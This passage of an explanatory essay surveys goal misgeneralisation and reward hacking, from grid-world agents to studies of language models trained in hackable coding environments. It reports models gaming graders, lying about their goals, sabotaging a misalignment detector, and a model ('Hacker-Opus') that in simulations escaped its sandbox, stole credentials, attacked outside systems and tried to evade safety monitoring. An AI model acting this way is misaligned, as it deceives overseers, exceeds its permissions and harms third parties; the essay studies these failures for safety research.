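In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. The agent had come to pursue keys even though the reward gave no credit for them, whereas in Van Roy's treasure example, the reward model gave credit to a means because people's comparisons did.

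A third agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward could not determine which choice was right, because the goal in training had always been both yellow and a line.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal or gives more frequent feedback. More varied training helps if it separates the proxy from the goal. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

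Training on average reward gives only a weak incentive to learn from rare cases. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere unusual, and an agent that always runs right misses it. The agent loses only 0.01 points on average, but its regret on that level is the full 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimise the largest expected regret. It proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximate optimisation of average reward but not of this worst-case objective. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The designer still has to include the unusual levels among those available for training.

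Goal misgeneralisation is easier to notice than reward hacking for anyone who is still measuring reward. The coin agent's score falls when the coin moves, which shows that something is wrong, while the score of the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt stays high.

### The same behaviour from opposite causes

When an agent does the wrong thing, its designer has to decide whether to change the measure or the training. A classroom example in Jueng's *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows why watching the agent may not be enough to tell which. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 10 points for reaching a goal in the far corner and loses 0.1 for each step before that. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode, and students can change the reward for falling in.

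The goal is eight steps from the start. With a discount factor of 0.95, heading for it is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38

The nearest pit is four steps away. If it pays R points, heading for it is worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

The pit is therefore the better choice only if R is above about 7.77.

| Reward for the pit | Value of heading for the pit | Value of heading for the goal | Best choice | Where trained agents went |
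|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in all 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in all 10 runs |

At +20, the agent has learned its task correctly and the measure is wrong. At +5, the goal still scores higher than the pit, but the agent hasn't finished learning. The pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. More exploration could correct the +5 agent, but it would only reinforce the +20 agent's choice. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking.

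Çağatan and Zhao's boat race raised a similar problem, since the trained models that went back and forth earned slightly less observed reward than another model that completed laps. Jueng could settle the question by computing the best policy, which is easy on a grid of 25 squares. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so researchers need other ways to find out what objective it pursues.

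### Models that reason about the grader

A language model may train on thousands of different tasks, but nearly all of them have a grader, the program or model that scores the output. Turner saw that this shared feature could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, for example, only the mazes strengthen its skill at mazes, but both can strengthen that habit. He added that such training equally favours agents that simply do the tasks.

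A language model can also learn to reason about its reward more easily than the robot with the button, because it has read about tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If it considers how its answer will be graded and then scores well, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how tasks were rewarded, graded or supervised during some of their capabilities-focused training.

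Such reasoning doesn't prove that the grader controls what a model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader and measuring how their behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

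They did this with two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for o3 that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and change its behaviour in response.

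Training GPT-OSS-120B on reward hacking had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The rise during o3's training was larger on some coding and alignment tests than on others.

These results weaken the prediction that trained models won't organise their behaviour around reward. They don't show that a model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' test would give the same result if the model satisfied graders to protect some other goal. A designer has reason to worry in either case, because the model's good behaviour depends on what it thinks somebody will reward.

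### From hacked tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that exploiting loopholes in coding tests can lead a model to misbehave well beyond those tests. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments where the cheats worked. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained.

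When the researchers asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then answered that its goal was to help people. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour.

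After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked for Anthropic: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, then removing that instruction when people use the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such instructions. They range from a request to hack, because this will help developers understand their environments, to a warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks. In Anthropic's experiment, instructions that encouraged hacking greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased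 it.

The likely explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from its reward. If a prompt forbids an exploit that still earns reward, training strengthens rule-breaking, whereas a model whose prompt permits the exploit can earn the same reward while following instructions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that a suitable prompt makes the model likely to show the unwanted behaviour from the start, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it generally. However, its experiments covered only training on written examples, not reinforcement learning.

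### Attempts to reproduce the spread

Attempts to repeat the result with open models have produced conflicting findings. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested versions of Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. The prompt that asked for hacking even produced the most misalignment on average. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates of misalignment and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

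Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score, including two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose when a model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but they scored similarly to models that had never hacked.

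Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 made-up documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four runs scoring higher than the other five would be 1 in 126.

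They suspect that the documents, which were meant to break an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour, strengthened it instead. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change the model.

Even when inoculation works, the model learns to hack, so training on the measure still doesn't teach the intended task. *Steering RL Training* tested whether inoculation would keep a small model from hacking once the prompt was gone. It found only modest and variable protection, with some loss of programming performance. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models can pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal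 state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

### Misbehaviour that stays with graded tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026), a study in which the misbehaviour had clearer boundaries. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable, to see what ordinary training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent or detect hacking.

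The model, called Hacker-Opus, did serious harm in simulations. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one test, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

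But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

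Two smaller results fit this pattern. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training models on fairly harmless hacks made them more willing to carry out more harmful ones, although all the tasks had a similar structure. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* shifted Qwen3.6-27B's internal activity towards its state when it expected automated grading rather than a human evaluator. This affected violence, falsehoods and reward hacking in safety tests, but the researchers say they aren't sure how to interpret it.

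*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the faults users see in ordinary work are habits left over from training and don't look like the pursuit of any goal. A commenter replied that growing evidence from several models contradicts this claim.

### Why the two Anthropic studies might differ

| Study | Model | Training | Where misbehaviour appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic model | Information about hacks, then real coding environments | Widely, but mainly in programming after training on human feedback |
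| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Competition programming problems | In some models and runs |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Hints about hacks, then problems with wrong tests | Across a range of tests |
| Qi and colleagues | Opus-class model | 80 production environments known to be hackable | Where there was a clear grader |

One possible explanation is what the model had read about hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents to teach their model about the hacks, and such documents can change behaviour by themselves. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing hacking without demonstrating it could increase or decrease a model's hacking. Jose and Stastny's documents increased one kind of misalignment even before the model had learned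 to hack. But misalignment also spread in their runs that used only hints, so documents can't be the whole explanation.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. If a model learns one cheat in one kind of task, a general tendency to cheat may explain its rewards as well as anything else. With 80 different environments, the common factor is more likely to be the grader, and a model that learns to satisfy graders has no reason to misbehave when there is no grader. This explanation extends Turner's argument about mazes and sonnets, but neither Anthropic study tested it directly.

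The model's other training is a third possible explanation, and the 2025 study gives it some support. After training on human feedback, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model also behaved well in conversation and badly in programming. Hacker-Opus may have kept its good behaviour in conversation for a similar reason. If so, the two studies differ less than they first appear to, although the earlier model sabotaged safety research and Qi and colleagues found no sign that theirs did. Deciding between these explanations would require changing one factor at a time in the same model.

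### What this changes for someone choosing a measure

Even if misbehaviour is limited to graded tasks, much useful work resembles them. An agent that writes software runs tests all day, and an agent in an office may see targets, reviews and automatic checks, any of which could look like a grader. Designers should therefore treat a crude test with loopholes as a risk to the model's behaviour elsewhere, as well as a waste of training on one task.

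Closing the loophole is the most direct remedy. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, training on a repaired version of the same problems produced much less misalignment than training on the faulty version. Closing loopholes takes continuous work, because a stronger agent finds faults that earlier checks missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that one developer audited its environments before training and then kept checking them against what its agents did. The developer made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the training run. Some widely used environments had leaked their answers, for instance by leaving the correct repair in a project's history. Others were broken, including one in which 982 tasks lacked programs they needed.

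A warning in the training prompt cannot replace these repairs. Adding "Don't cheat!" to tests of finished models reduced cheating, but the same warning can do harm during training if cheating is still rewarded. Inoculation prompting is more useful as a backup against loopholes that nobody has found. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses it this way when training Claude.

When designers test a model, they also need to vary what it believes about its grader. Hacker-Opus took part in every simulated attack based on recent incidents, yet Qi and colleagues say ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of a problem. Designers would be more likely to expose such a model if they gave it the same request twice, once with a visible grader that rewards harm and once with no grader.
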